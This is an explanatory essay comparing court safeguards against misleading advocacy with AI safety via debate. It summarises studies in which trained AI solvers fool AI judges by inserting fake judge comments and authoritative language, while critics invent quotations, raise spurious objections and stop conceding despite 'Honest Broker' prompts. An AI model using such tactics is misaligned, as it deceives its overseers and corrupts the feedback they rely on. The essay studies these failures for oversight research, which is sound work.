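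Discussion can make AI judges less accurate. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had been told to hold the true belief. Accuracy in those panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so the one mistaken judge sometimes talked the other two out of the right answer.

Judges in a minority gave way more often than judges in a majority, even when they were right. When the panels did not have to agree, a lone judge with a true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with a false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models and gave them different personas. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven identical judges declined slightly. Because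 the mixed panels varied both models and personas, it is unclear which made the difference. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

A court can't do much about this kind of similarity, but it at least draws its jurors from different households. Someone who uses seven copies of one model as a jury will mostly get the same opinion from each.

### Can jurors check what experts tell them?

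Elasky and colleagues' two conditions are a useful test for a real jury. The first seems easy to meet, because almost any pathologist knows more about blood clots than the jurors do. But the critic in their experiment could agree with the proposer, and an expert hired to oppose usually can't. Suppose 70 out of 100 reports are sound, and the other side's expert attacks all 100. Even if that expert knows exactly which 30 are flawed, jurors can't tell from the attacks alone and can learn it only from the expert's reasons.

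The answer then depends on the second condition, whether jurors can check those reasons. Sometimes they can. The trial judge in the Castro case could see without a degree in genetics that one DNA sample had three bands and the other had five. Cooper and colleagues' mock jurors paid little attention to credentials when an expert spoke plainly, and students with lower maths scores did well on easy problems once they could read the reasons.

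Courts mostly call experts about questions that jurors can't check for themselves. The jury researcher Valerie Hans lists research methods, statistics and probability estimates among the evidence that jurors find hardest. Sally Clark's jurors heard that it was wrong to square the probability of one cot death, but a juror who didn't understand statistical independence couldn't check that objection and could only weigh it against the word of an eminent paediatrician.

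The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were not much better placed. They read short arguments about unfamiliar technology and had no documents to consult or program to run. They improved anyway, so judges can apparently gain something from comparing how plausible two arguments sound. That might be enough when the debaters are only following instructions to argue a side, but it protects much less against a debater that has learned from thousands of verdicts what sounds plausible to people.

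## What happens when one side is more skilled, or both are trained to win?

Lawyers differ in ability, preparation and money, and a fact-finder who can't check the arguments may reward the better advocate instead of the better case. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because good lawyers can choose promising cases and rich clients can hire good lawyers. Philadelphia's system for defending people accused of murder happened to remove most of that choice.

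### Two kinds of lawyer in Philadelphia

About 95% of murder defendants in Philadelphia cannot afford a lawyer, so the county provides one. From April 1993, a court clerk assigned every fifth such defendant to the Defender Association, a non-profit organisation of public defenders. A judge appointed private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

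A defendant's place in the queue had nothing to do with the evidence, so the two groups should have had equally strong cases on average. Many defendants later changed lawyers, for example because the public defenders had once represented a witness. At the formal arraignment, an early hearing on the charges, only 59.2% of those assigned a public defender still had one, while 15.5% of those assigned a private lawyer had switched to one. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared the groups by their original assignment and scaled up the difference. Of the defendants assigned a private lawyer, 26.2% received life sentences, against 19.5% of those assigned a public defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. Being assigned a public defender raised the share who actually had one by only 43.7 points, so having one cut the chance of a life sentence by about 6.7 ÷ 0.437 = 15 points.

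After adjusting for criminal records and other differences, Anderson and Heaton estimate that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62%. The reduction also appeared when they compared defendants in the same case, who faced largely the same witnesses and police work. Public defenders also cut the expected time in prison by 24% and murder convictions by 19%, although the result for murder convictions is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. They made no clear difference to whether a defendant was convicted of any charge.

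Eloquence before a jury probably explains only part of this. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton think many of them avoided a murder conviction by admitting a lesser charge. The appointed lawyers had poor incentives to prepare. They received a flat $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. The public defenders earned salaries and worked in pairs, with investigators.

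Nobody knows how many of the defendants were guilty, so the study can't show which lawyers produced more accurate results. The public defenders' clients may have got off too lightly, or the other defendants may have been punished too harshly because their lawyers were badly prepared. But the evidence against the two groups was equally strong on average, so the two sets of sentences can't both have been right.

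### Experts whom nobody answered

A badly funded defence may also have no expert. Peter Neufeld, who helped challenge the DNA evidence against Castro, later studied trials in which the defence had done much less. Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution and the defendant was convicted but later cleared by DNA tests. In 82 of the trials (60%), an analyst drew conclusions that misstated the data or had no supporting data. These analysts worked for 52 different laboratories, practices and hospitals, so a few bad analysts can't account for the problem.

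The defence called its own expert in only 19 of the 137 trials. Defence lawyers seldom objected to the invalid testimony and rarely exposed it in cross-examination.

One of the convicted men was Gary Dotson, whom an Illinois jury found guilty of rape in 1979. An analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which about 11% of white people have. The analyst did not mention that the woman also had type B blood and that her own fluids could have produced the result, so any man could have left the semen. Unlike the mistake in Sally Clark's trial, this one was simple enough for an opposing expert to explain in two sentences.

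Having an expert did not always help. Gerald Davis's expert, who earned $100 for the case, testified that the semen definitely did not come from Davis, but Davis was still convicted.

Garrett and Neufeld warn that the trials they studied, mostly rape trials from the 1980s, can't show how common invalid testimony is, because all of them ended in the conviction of an innocent person. The trials are also weak evidence of how much a defence expert helps, because the collection excludes any trial in which an expert persuaded the jury to acquit.

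### AI advocates before AI judges

With AI advocates, researchers can hold the case fixed and change only who argues it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) did this with 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one appeal judge had dissented in each case, which suggests that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides of every case. An AI judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different models, and named the winner. The study used 20 versions of the judge, which varied in model size and amount of reasoning.

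Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so if the judge had ignored the advocates' skill, each would have won about half the time. Stronger advocates won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These cases have no agreed right answers, so nobody can measure the judges' accuracy. High win rates are still a concern. Suppose each case does have a right answer and an advocate is on the right side in half of its trials. If it wins 90% of all its trials, it must win 80% of those in which it is wrong, even if it wins every trial in which it is right. If it wins 63%, it must win at least 26% of those in which it is wrong. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but this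 does little to ease the concern, because those judges could rely on genuine quotations.

The judges also responded to things that have nothing to do with law. In trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, reversing the order in which the judge read the two sides changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The judge at 58%, a small version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, was also the one least affected by the advocates' skill. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and chose partly at random. When it read only an argument against its original answer, it changed its answer 82% of the time. A judge may therefore be unaffected by the advocates' skill because it doesn't understand their arguments.

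The stronger advocates won partly on the substance of their arguments. An advocate given a summary of the real lawyers' arguments beat a copy of itself without the summary in all eight comparisons, though mostly by small margins, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are at best a rough guide to which arguments were better.

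In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle says that the more persuadable a judge is, the bigger the advantage for whoever can afford the best advocate. Similarly, in Tullock's model, spending more raises a side's chance of winning. AI debate can avoid this kind of inequality by having a model argue against a copy of itself. But training makes both copies better at winning without necessarily making the judge better at judging.

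### Learning to fool a judge

A model trained without an opponent can learn to get wrong answers past a weak judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, rewarding answers that a fixed AI judge considered correct. The smaller model initially solved 33% of the test problems. After 150 rounds of training with one weak judge, it solved 2%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to nearly 100%. With the best judge tested, the share accepted rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

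In judge hacking, a model fools the judge evaluating it. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less badly. Most of the judges were larger than the models they judged, so a judge can be fooled even when it is not the weaker party.

The accepted mistakes were often simple. In one solution, the numbers of pictures drawn by three children were correct (5, 8 and 28), but their total was given as 31 instead of 41, and a judge with seven billion parameters accepted it. An opponent could have pointed out the error in one line, which is a good reason to think debate might help.

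### Adding a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on much larger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge sets the rewards used to train a system. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but, except in one comparison run, used them only to measure the results.

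In the one-player version, the model acted as a solver and wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. The solver chose which answer to defend. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution, whether the solution was right or wrong. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

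Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

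Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for judgement unrelated to the truth. Like Elasky and colleagues' measure, it exposes a judge who approves nearly everything. The score fell steadily in one-player training but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

Debate also produced a modest gain in the solver's best accuracy on problems it had not trained on.

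| What decided the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on the correct answers gives a rough ceiling. Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the one-player version and that ceiling, or 45%. This percentage is approximate because the ceiling comes from a single run, compared with three runs for the one-player version and four for debate.

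The more useful result is that accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. People would use this kind of training on questions without an answer key, so they couldn't tell when a one-player system had reached its peak and would probably train it too long. Comparing the two peaks therefore makes the one-player system look better than it would probably be in practice.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of the training went into solving problems. A solver that learns more slowly should also take longer to discover how to fool the judge. However, when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training, neither role seemed to improve consistently after about 40% of the run. Accuracy held up well after that point, so slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

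### A weaker judge and another round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With no critic, the solver learned to fool this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's performance, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both a critique and a reply, the solver nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply had made no difference in early tests with the normal judge, presumably because that judge was already performing well enough without it.

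This supports the hope that debate can partly make up for a judge's weakness. The judge did better after reading both sides, even though neither argued as the designers had wanted. The critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem and wrote in bold and capitals. The solver also used capitals in its reply and accused the critic of bad behaviour.

The team also tried telling the debaters to be dishonest. At first, a solver told to give wrong answers did so, and sometimes revealed the instruction. Training soon taught it to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The same happened without a critic, though the solver later fooled the judge, as before. With the handicapped judge, the researchers told both debaters to mislead. The solver still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them.

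Prompting a model to be dishonest is a mild test of dishonesty, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The solver could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer, so the reward led it to depart from its instructions. A system that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change.

The same pressure can override good instructions. The critic's usual prompt was to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding lost it votes. It pointed out some steps the solver had skipped, but also raised quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic wasn't trained to win, so it lost nothing by agreeing with a right answer.

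### Why the critics needed a word limit

In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. The judge favored longer text, and the critic learned to exploit this bias. A long critique can probably also raise more objections than a weak judge can check.

Once this happens, the solver has little incentive to be correct, because correct and incorrect solutions both receive close to zero reward. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The solver's original solution had no length limit.

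Debaters can't fully explain some errors within the 150-word limit. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem in the iceberg debates, where honest debaters struggled to expose an ambiguity within 250 characters. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless the designers restrict them.

### Why the training studies disagree

Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on maths problems in 2026, with a weaker AI judge, and got a more worrying result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse as training went on.

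Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the problems it was given, and judging the solutions was nearly as easy. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their own model had room to improve at both solving and criticising without such a limit.

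This could matter because an honest critic can win only against wrong solutions. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, it can win against the other 30. If 95 are right, it can win against only five, and any further wins must come from misleading the judge. Limiting the model's reasoning creates more errors for the critic to find, but it also makes the critic worse at finding them. This may not be the full explanation, since the two studies also differed in their models and training methods. Critics hacked the judge in both studies, although the word limit stopped this in Kenton and colleagues' study.

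A third study gives reason to ask whether critics need training at all. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by choosing the best of many samples, with more samples standing in for more training. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 replies to each critique. They then calculated what would happen if the solver submitted whichever of several solutions the judge scored highest and the critic chose among its critiques in the same way.

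On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect. Choosing the best of ten critiques had no detectable advantage over using an ordinary one, but Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in the main experiment and could easily have missed a small benefit. A reply from the solver helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

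Kenton and colleagues found almost the opposite in preliminary tests, where debates with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. They concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver.

Choosing the best sample starts afresh with each question, while training lets the solver reuse a trick that worked on an earlier one. Suppose one solution in 1,000 impersonates the judge. If the solver picks from 20 samples, such a solution will be available on only about 2% of questions. Training can reward the trick whenever it appears, making it more common each time until nearly every solution contains it. A solver in training could also learn which mistakes a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its method can't detect habits that spread across questions in this way.

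This makes Kenton and colleagues' result the better guide to real training, though they describe their tests of fixed critics only briefly. An untrained critic may be enough when a system chooses among a few answers, but not when the solver has thousands of chances to adapt.

### Is equal skill enough?

Matching a model against itself removes the kind of advantage that the public defenders had in Philadelphia and that GPT-5.1 had over GPT-4o, but it doesn't make the two roles equally easy. The critic with no word limit had the same abilities as the solver and still won almost every time, because its role gave it a better opportunity to exploit the judge. Designers therefore have to match the debaters' abilities and also write rules that don't favor either role.

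Kenton and colleagues also tried an even more equal contest, in which they showed the judge two solutions by the same model and rewarded the one it preferred, with neither side able to criticise the other. The model learned to hack the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Competition between equals can make matters worse if the judge only has to choose the more appealing answer, so the benefit of debate seems to depend on the criticism.

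Even a critic that knows the truth may fail to convince the judge of it. In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for recognising whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn what would convince it. Better critics can't help such a judge much, and when both sides are equally skilled, the outcome depends on whatever else influences the judge.

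Maths is also a favourable subject for these experiments because an objection to a calculation is often easy to check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question involves values or has no definite answer.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues' 2025 sketch of one for debate assumes that training will make the system good at the debate game and that a system good at the game will be mostly honest. Kenton and colleagues' solver became more accurate as it learned to win, which gives these assumptions some support. Their critic, though, became less likely to acknowledge that a solution was correct. After training, people would normally use only the solver's answers, but the same model had learned both roles, and the researchers did not test whether the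 critic's behavior carried over to other tasks.

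## Which court rules against misleading advocacy could AI debate adopt?

Kenton and colleagues had to cap the length of critiques because critics were winning almost every debate by writing more. Courts restrict advocates much more, since few lawyers trust an opponent to expose everything misleading. A trial judge can keep evidence from the jury, examine an expert's methods or appoint another expert. AI debate could adopt versions of most of these safeguards, though there is often little evidence that they help even in court.

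### Keeping misleading arguments from the judge

In American federal courts, the parties may generally present any relevant evidence, meaning anything that makes a fact in the case even slightly more or less probable. But Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A gruesome photograph, for example, may add little to a pathologist's description but make jurors want to convict somebody. Other rules exclude whole types of evidence, such as a defendant's past misdeeds when the prosecution offers them only to show bad character.

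Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, has proposed treating AI debates the same way. Designers could train debaters not to make certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove such arguments before the debate judge reads them. O'Keefe reasons that evidence law comes from long experience of high-stakes arguments before human judges, so it should contain lessons about what misleads people.

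One reader asked why anyone should expect these rules to have evolved towards truth, since courts have other aims and the people who changed the rules may have been wrong about what misleads jurors. O'Keefe answered that truth is the rules' stated aim and that most rules that exclude evidence make sense as corrections for predictable errors in human reasoning. Some do not, such as attorney-client privilege, but courts interpret those narrowly.

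A rule of evidence can aim at truth and still rest on a wrong guess about what misleads jurors, and many of these rules are older than any experiment on that question. Evidence law is therefore more useful to debate designers as a list of tactics that might mislead a judge than as a code to copy. Designers can test each tactic by running the same debate with and without it.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a human bias, by making them longer, adding needless jargon, including logical fallacies, or trying to anchor the judge to information from early in the debate. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

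The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two sides were otherwise equally convincing, the one using such a device would win about 59% of the time. The researchers gave the devices to the right side as often as to the wrong one, so this advantage didn't come from being right. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study doesn't show which one a designer should ban first.

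Two choices probably made the effect larger. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, and they left the opponent's speeches as they were, so the opponent had no chance to reply to a fallacy. But training also favours whatever changes verdicts, so a trained debater might find stronger devices than these.

A mediator could easily deal with length and jargon, such as by rewriting both sides' speeches in plain words and to the same length. Fallacies are harder, because seeing that an argument misleads often takes knowledge of the subject. If a mediator could reliably recognise misleading arguments on difficult questions, it would be a better judge than the one it was helping. If it couldn't, it might delete the honest debater's best point, and the debaters would learn in training which misleading arguments it misses. Screening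 therefore seems most promising for features that have no bearing on the answer.

Trial judges can also let the jury hear the evidence and tell jurors how to use it. According to the official notes to Rule 403 in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013), a judge considering exclusion should ask whether such an instruction would work instead. These instructions often fail. In 2006, Steblay and colleagues combined 48 studies of mock jurors and found that inadmissible evidence affected verdicts, and telling jurors to ignore it did not necessarily remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why they should ignore it.

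Instructions have not reliably protected AI judges either. Kenton and colleagues told the judge in their one-player training to ignore persuasive language, but the solver still learned to fool it. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes a more specific warning. A third AI system would flag the subclaims most likely to exploit human biases, and human judges would rate the truth of each subclaim before choosing a winner. A warning about a specific claim may work better than a general one, but the judge still reads the claim and could be swayed by it.

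### Screening an expert's methods

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court gave trial judges the job of keeping unreliable science away from juries. It suggested they ask whether the expert's theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether scientists in the field accept it. Later decisions extended this role to every kind of expert and let judges reject a conclusion that goes too far beyond the data.

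Rule 702 now contains the main requirements for expert testimony. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the party calling the expert has had to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets these requirements, according to the text in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*.

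The amendment took six years of committee work, according to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the committee's reporter. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* says it corrected more than two decades of missteps by many federal courts. Opponents complained that it would let trial judges take over the jury's job. Eighteen months later, lawyers and courts still disagreed about whether the rule had changed much, according to the law firm DiCello Levitt's *Unpacking Rule Changes on Expert Testimony*.

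Screening helps only if the trial judge can tell good methods from bad. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state trial judges and reported in 2001 that most supported having judges screen expert evidence, but only about one in 20 clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable or for a method to have an error rate. The trial judge in the Castro case did exclude a bad DNA match, but only after a 12-week hearing. Screening worked there because the dispute between experts had already educated the judge.

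Debate designers can avoid some of this difficulty by screening for things that are easy to check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read, and the system certified that each quotation was genuine. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to reject any solution that relied on an advanced mathematical result without proving it, because the solver might have invented the result. Like the amended Rule 702, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but it also rejects correct solutions that cite a real theorem without proving it.

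The committee behind Rule 702 also worried about overconfidence. In a proposed note quoted in Team Evidence's *2023 Amendment*, it advised forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty. AI debate may be able to enforce this better than courts can. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters attach a confidence to each point. A system can then penalise a debater whose claims made with 90% confidence often turn out false, as long as someone eventually learns the answers.

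Courts punish perjury, and debate judges may penalise lies without being told to. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were not told to punish lying heavily, but they usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. A heavy penalty makes lying riskier for a debater who expects to be caught, but it also gives debaters more to gain by persuading the judge that an honest opponent has lied. The fines in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments avoided this problem because honest experts never had to pay them.

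### Experts who answer to the court

Rule 706 is a rarely used American counterpart to Germany's system of court-appointed experts. It lets a federal trial judge appoint an expert, who must report any findings to both parties and can be cross-examined by either. The parties can still call their own experts. The rule is meant to help when partisan experts give the jury opposite accounts and the jury can't tell which one most scientists believe.

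American litigation over silicone breast implants had this problem in the 1990s. Thousands of women claimed that implants had caused immune system diseases, and juries reached conflicting verdicts. In 1996 Sam Pointer, the trial judge coordinating the federal cases, appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. About two years later, they reported that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, reached a similar conclusion in 1999. This is better evidence than most trials provide, because a second body examined the same question.

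Such appointments are rare. In a survey by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, 81% of federal trial judges had never made one. Asked why, many judges said that few of their cases needed an appointed expert, and many did not want to interfere with the parties' control of the evidence. Others realised too late that they needed help, or had trouble finding a suitable expert and arranging payment. None of these reasons suggests that appointed experts give bad advice. Judges who had used one nearly always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice, though this is worrying if the expert is wrong.

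The obvious counterpart in AI debate is a neutral AI adviser whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict. Payment and delay would be minor problems, but choosing the adviser would be a serious one, because debate is meant for questions beyond human ability, where nobody knows which systems to trust. An adviser known to be honest and as knowledgeable as the debaters would make the debate unnecessary. A weaker adviser that people have good reason to trust could still help with small questions, such as whether a program fails on the input a critic has named.

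England has tried to change the partisan expert's loyalties instead. Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, in force since 1999, says that an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the paying client. This would restrain an expert who knowingly slants evidence and fears punishment, but it is much less likely to restrain one who has come to favour the client without noticing. Short's small experiment found no clear benefit from reminding people of such a duty.

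AI debate has already had a version of this problem. Kenton and colleagues told a critic to be an "Honest Broker", but by the end of training it had almost stopped conceding that solutions were right. The critic lost reward whenever it conceded, whereas an English expert who favours the client at least risks criticism from the court and a damaged reputation. An AI debater is unlikely to keep following a duty to the judge during training unless the reward supports it.

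Part 35 also lets the court order the parties to share a single joint expert, whom both sides instruct and normally split the fee for. According to a British government review in 2001, joint experts had worked well and probably encouraged earlier settlements. Earlier settlement benefits the parties, but it doesn't show that joint experts are more often right. If a joint expert makes a mistake, there may be nobody who knows enough to notice, so English courts sometimes let a dissatisfied party consult another expert.

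Debaters could similarly share a source for facts that both need. If they disagree about whether a program runs, for example, they could agree in advance on a test and let a tool run it, so that neither could report only the output that helps its case. They would still argue about what the result means. Sharing a source would address one of the few advantages that one copy of a model can have over another, which is private information from a search or an experiment.

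### Questioning experts together

In an ordinary trial, the two sides' experts may testify days apart, and each answers only the questions lawyers choose to ask. Many Australian courts and tribunals use concurrent evidence, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. They then testify side by side. The judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and they can question each other and comment on each other's answers. The lawyers may still question them.

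Support for concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, comes mostly from the opinions of people who have used it. In a 2005 evaluation by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, most tribunal members said it made the experts' evidence easier to compare. They were probably right, but that doesn't show whether their decisions improved. Testifying together may also increase a fluent expert's advantage over a hesitant one.

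AI debaters already answer each other, so the joint statement would be the new element. They could begin by listing the points they agree on, so that the judge could concentrate on the rest. This might have helped in OpenAI's physics debates, where judges lost track of which objections remained. But a debater who concedes an important point in a zero-sum debate usually helps its opponent, whereas the experts who met during the Castro hearing could admit a mistake without automatically losing anything. Jiang and colleagues' cooperative models conceded freely, but they had not been trained to win.

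A joint statement of the points the debaters agree on should reduce what the judge has to read, but it should not settle those points. If two copies of a model have both learned that people believe a certain falsehood, they may list it as agreed. The judge, or a separate model, would therefore need to check some of the agreed points at random.

### Experts who do not know their client

Another way to prevent an expert from favouring the client is to hide who the client is. Christopher Robertson proposed that an intermediary should choose the expert, pass on the case file and pay the fee, without revealing which side wants the opinion. The fee would be the same whatever the expert concluded.

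Robertson and Yokum (2012) tested how jurors respond to blinded experts, who don't know which side is their client. In an online experiment, 275 mock jurors watched a video of a medical malpractice trial with one expert on each side. In some versions one expert was blinded, and in the control version neither was. Jurors found blinded experts more credible, and a blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called them. In the control version, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Doubling the odds for the side with the blinded expert would raise that figure to about 63% if the patient called the expert, and lower it to about 30% if the doctor did.

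These results show that blinding makes experts more persuasive, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate. The researchers had written the case to include negligent care, so the blinded defence expert made jurors more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Blinding would improve accuracy only if blinded experts are right more often than ordinary ones, which Murrie and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect.

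Blinding also fails if clients can discard opinions they dislike. Suppose 30% of specialists would support a patient's claim. A patient who consults one blinded expert has a 30% chance of getting a favourable opinion, but a patient who secretly consults five has an 83% chance of getting at least one. The jury would then hear from an unbiased expert who was not chosen at random, so it needs to know how many others the patient asked.

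A debater has to know which answer to defend, so it can't be blind to its side. But designers could go further than the cross-examination of copies that Barnes and colleagues devised by asking a fresh model about one disputed step, without revealing which debater needs it to be true. They would have to record every request, because otherwise a debater could ask 20 times and show the judge only the one answer that helped its case.

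### When a jury helps

Juries are meant to protect against the error or prejudice of one person, and the Condorcet jury theorem is the mathematics behind this idea. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original version assumes that voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and vote independently. A majority vote is then more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such results as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions.

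Suppose three jurors are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single juror.

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that AI debate is vulnerable when a judge makes systematic errors, because debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge each debate. He expects this to help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but warns that voting can amplify an error that jurors share.

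A vote can do worse than one juror, even though shared errors only brought the example above back to 60%, because a juror who is usually right may still be usually wrong about a particular kind of question. Suppose there are 100 questions, and most people hold the same misconception about ten of them. Each juror has an 80% chance of being right about an ordinary question but only a 30% chance on one of those ten. Apart from the misconception, the jurors vote independently.

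| Jurors | Ordinary questions | Questions with a shared misconception | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 82.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 89.7% |

A researcher who looked only at the last column would choose the largest jury, but a debater trained to win would look for questions like those in the third column, where that jury is the easiest to fool. This matters most in recursive debates, which narrow a long argument to one small claim for the judge to decide. A dishonest debater can help choose that claim, so even if people are rarely wrong, it needs only one path through the argument that leads to something they are wrong about.

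*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) addresses the same weakness. A guarantee about debate has to assume some limit on human error, written ε, and the first reader to comment asked how to choose ε. Measuring human error on ordinary questions would not settle this, because debaters don't choose their questions at random.

Voudouris developed the idea with Witte and Akata in another 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues say it leaves open how to use jurors' confidence, how varied a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI models. Their own experiments with panels offer early evidence on all four. But the debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for a panel's blind spots, so the experiments test average questions rather than dangerous ones.

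Real juries have shared blind spots too. Adding more people who didn't understand statistical independence to Sally Clark's jury would have done little to protect her from Meadow's figure, though adding a statistician might have. For AI debate, this suggests choosing jurors who are likely to make different mistakes, even if some are a little less accurate on average.

### How many votes a panel of AI judges is worth

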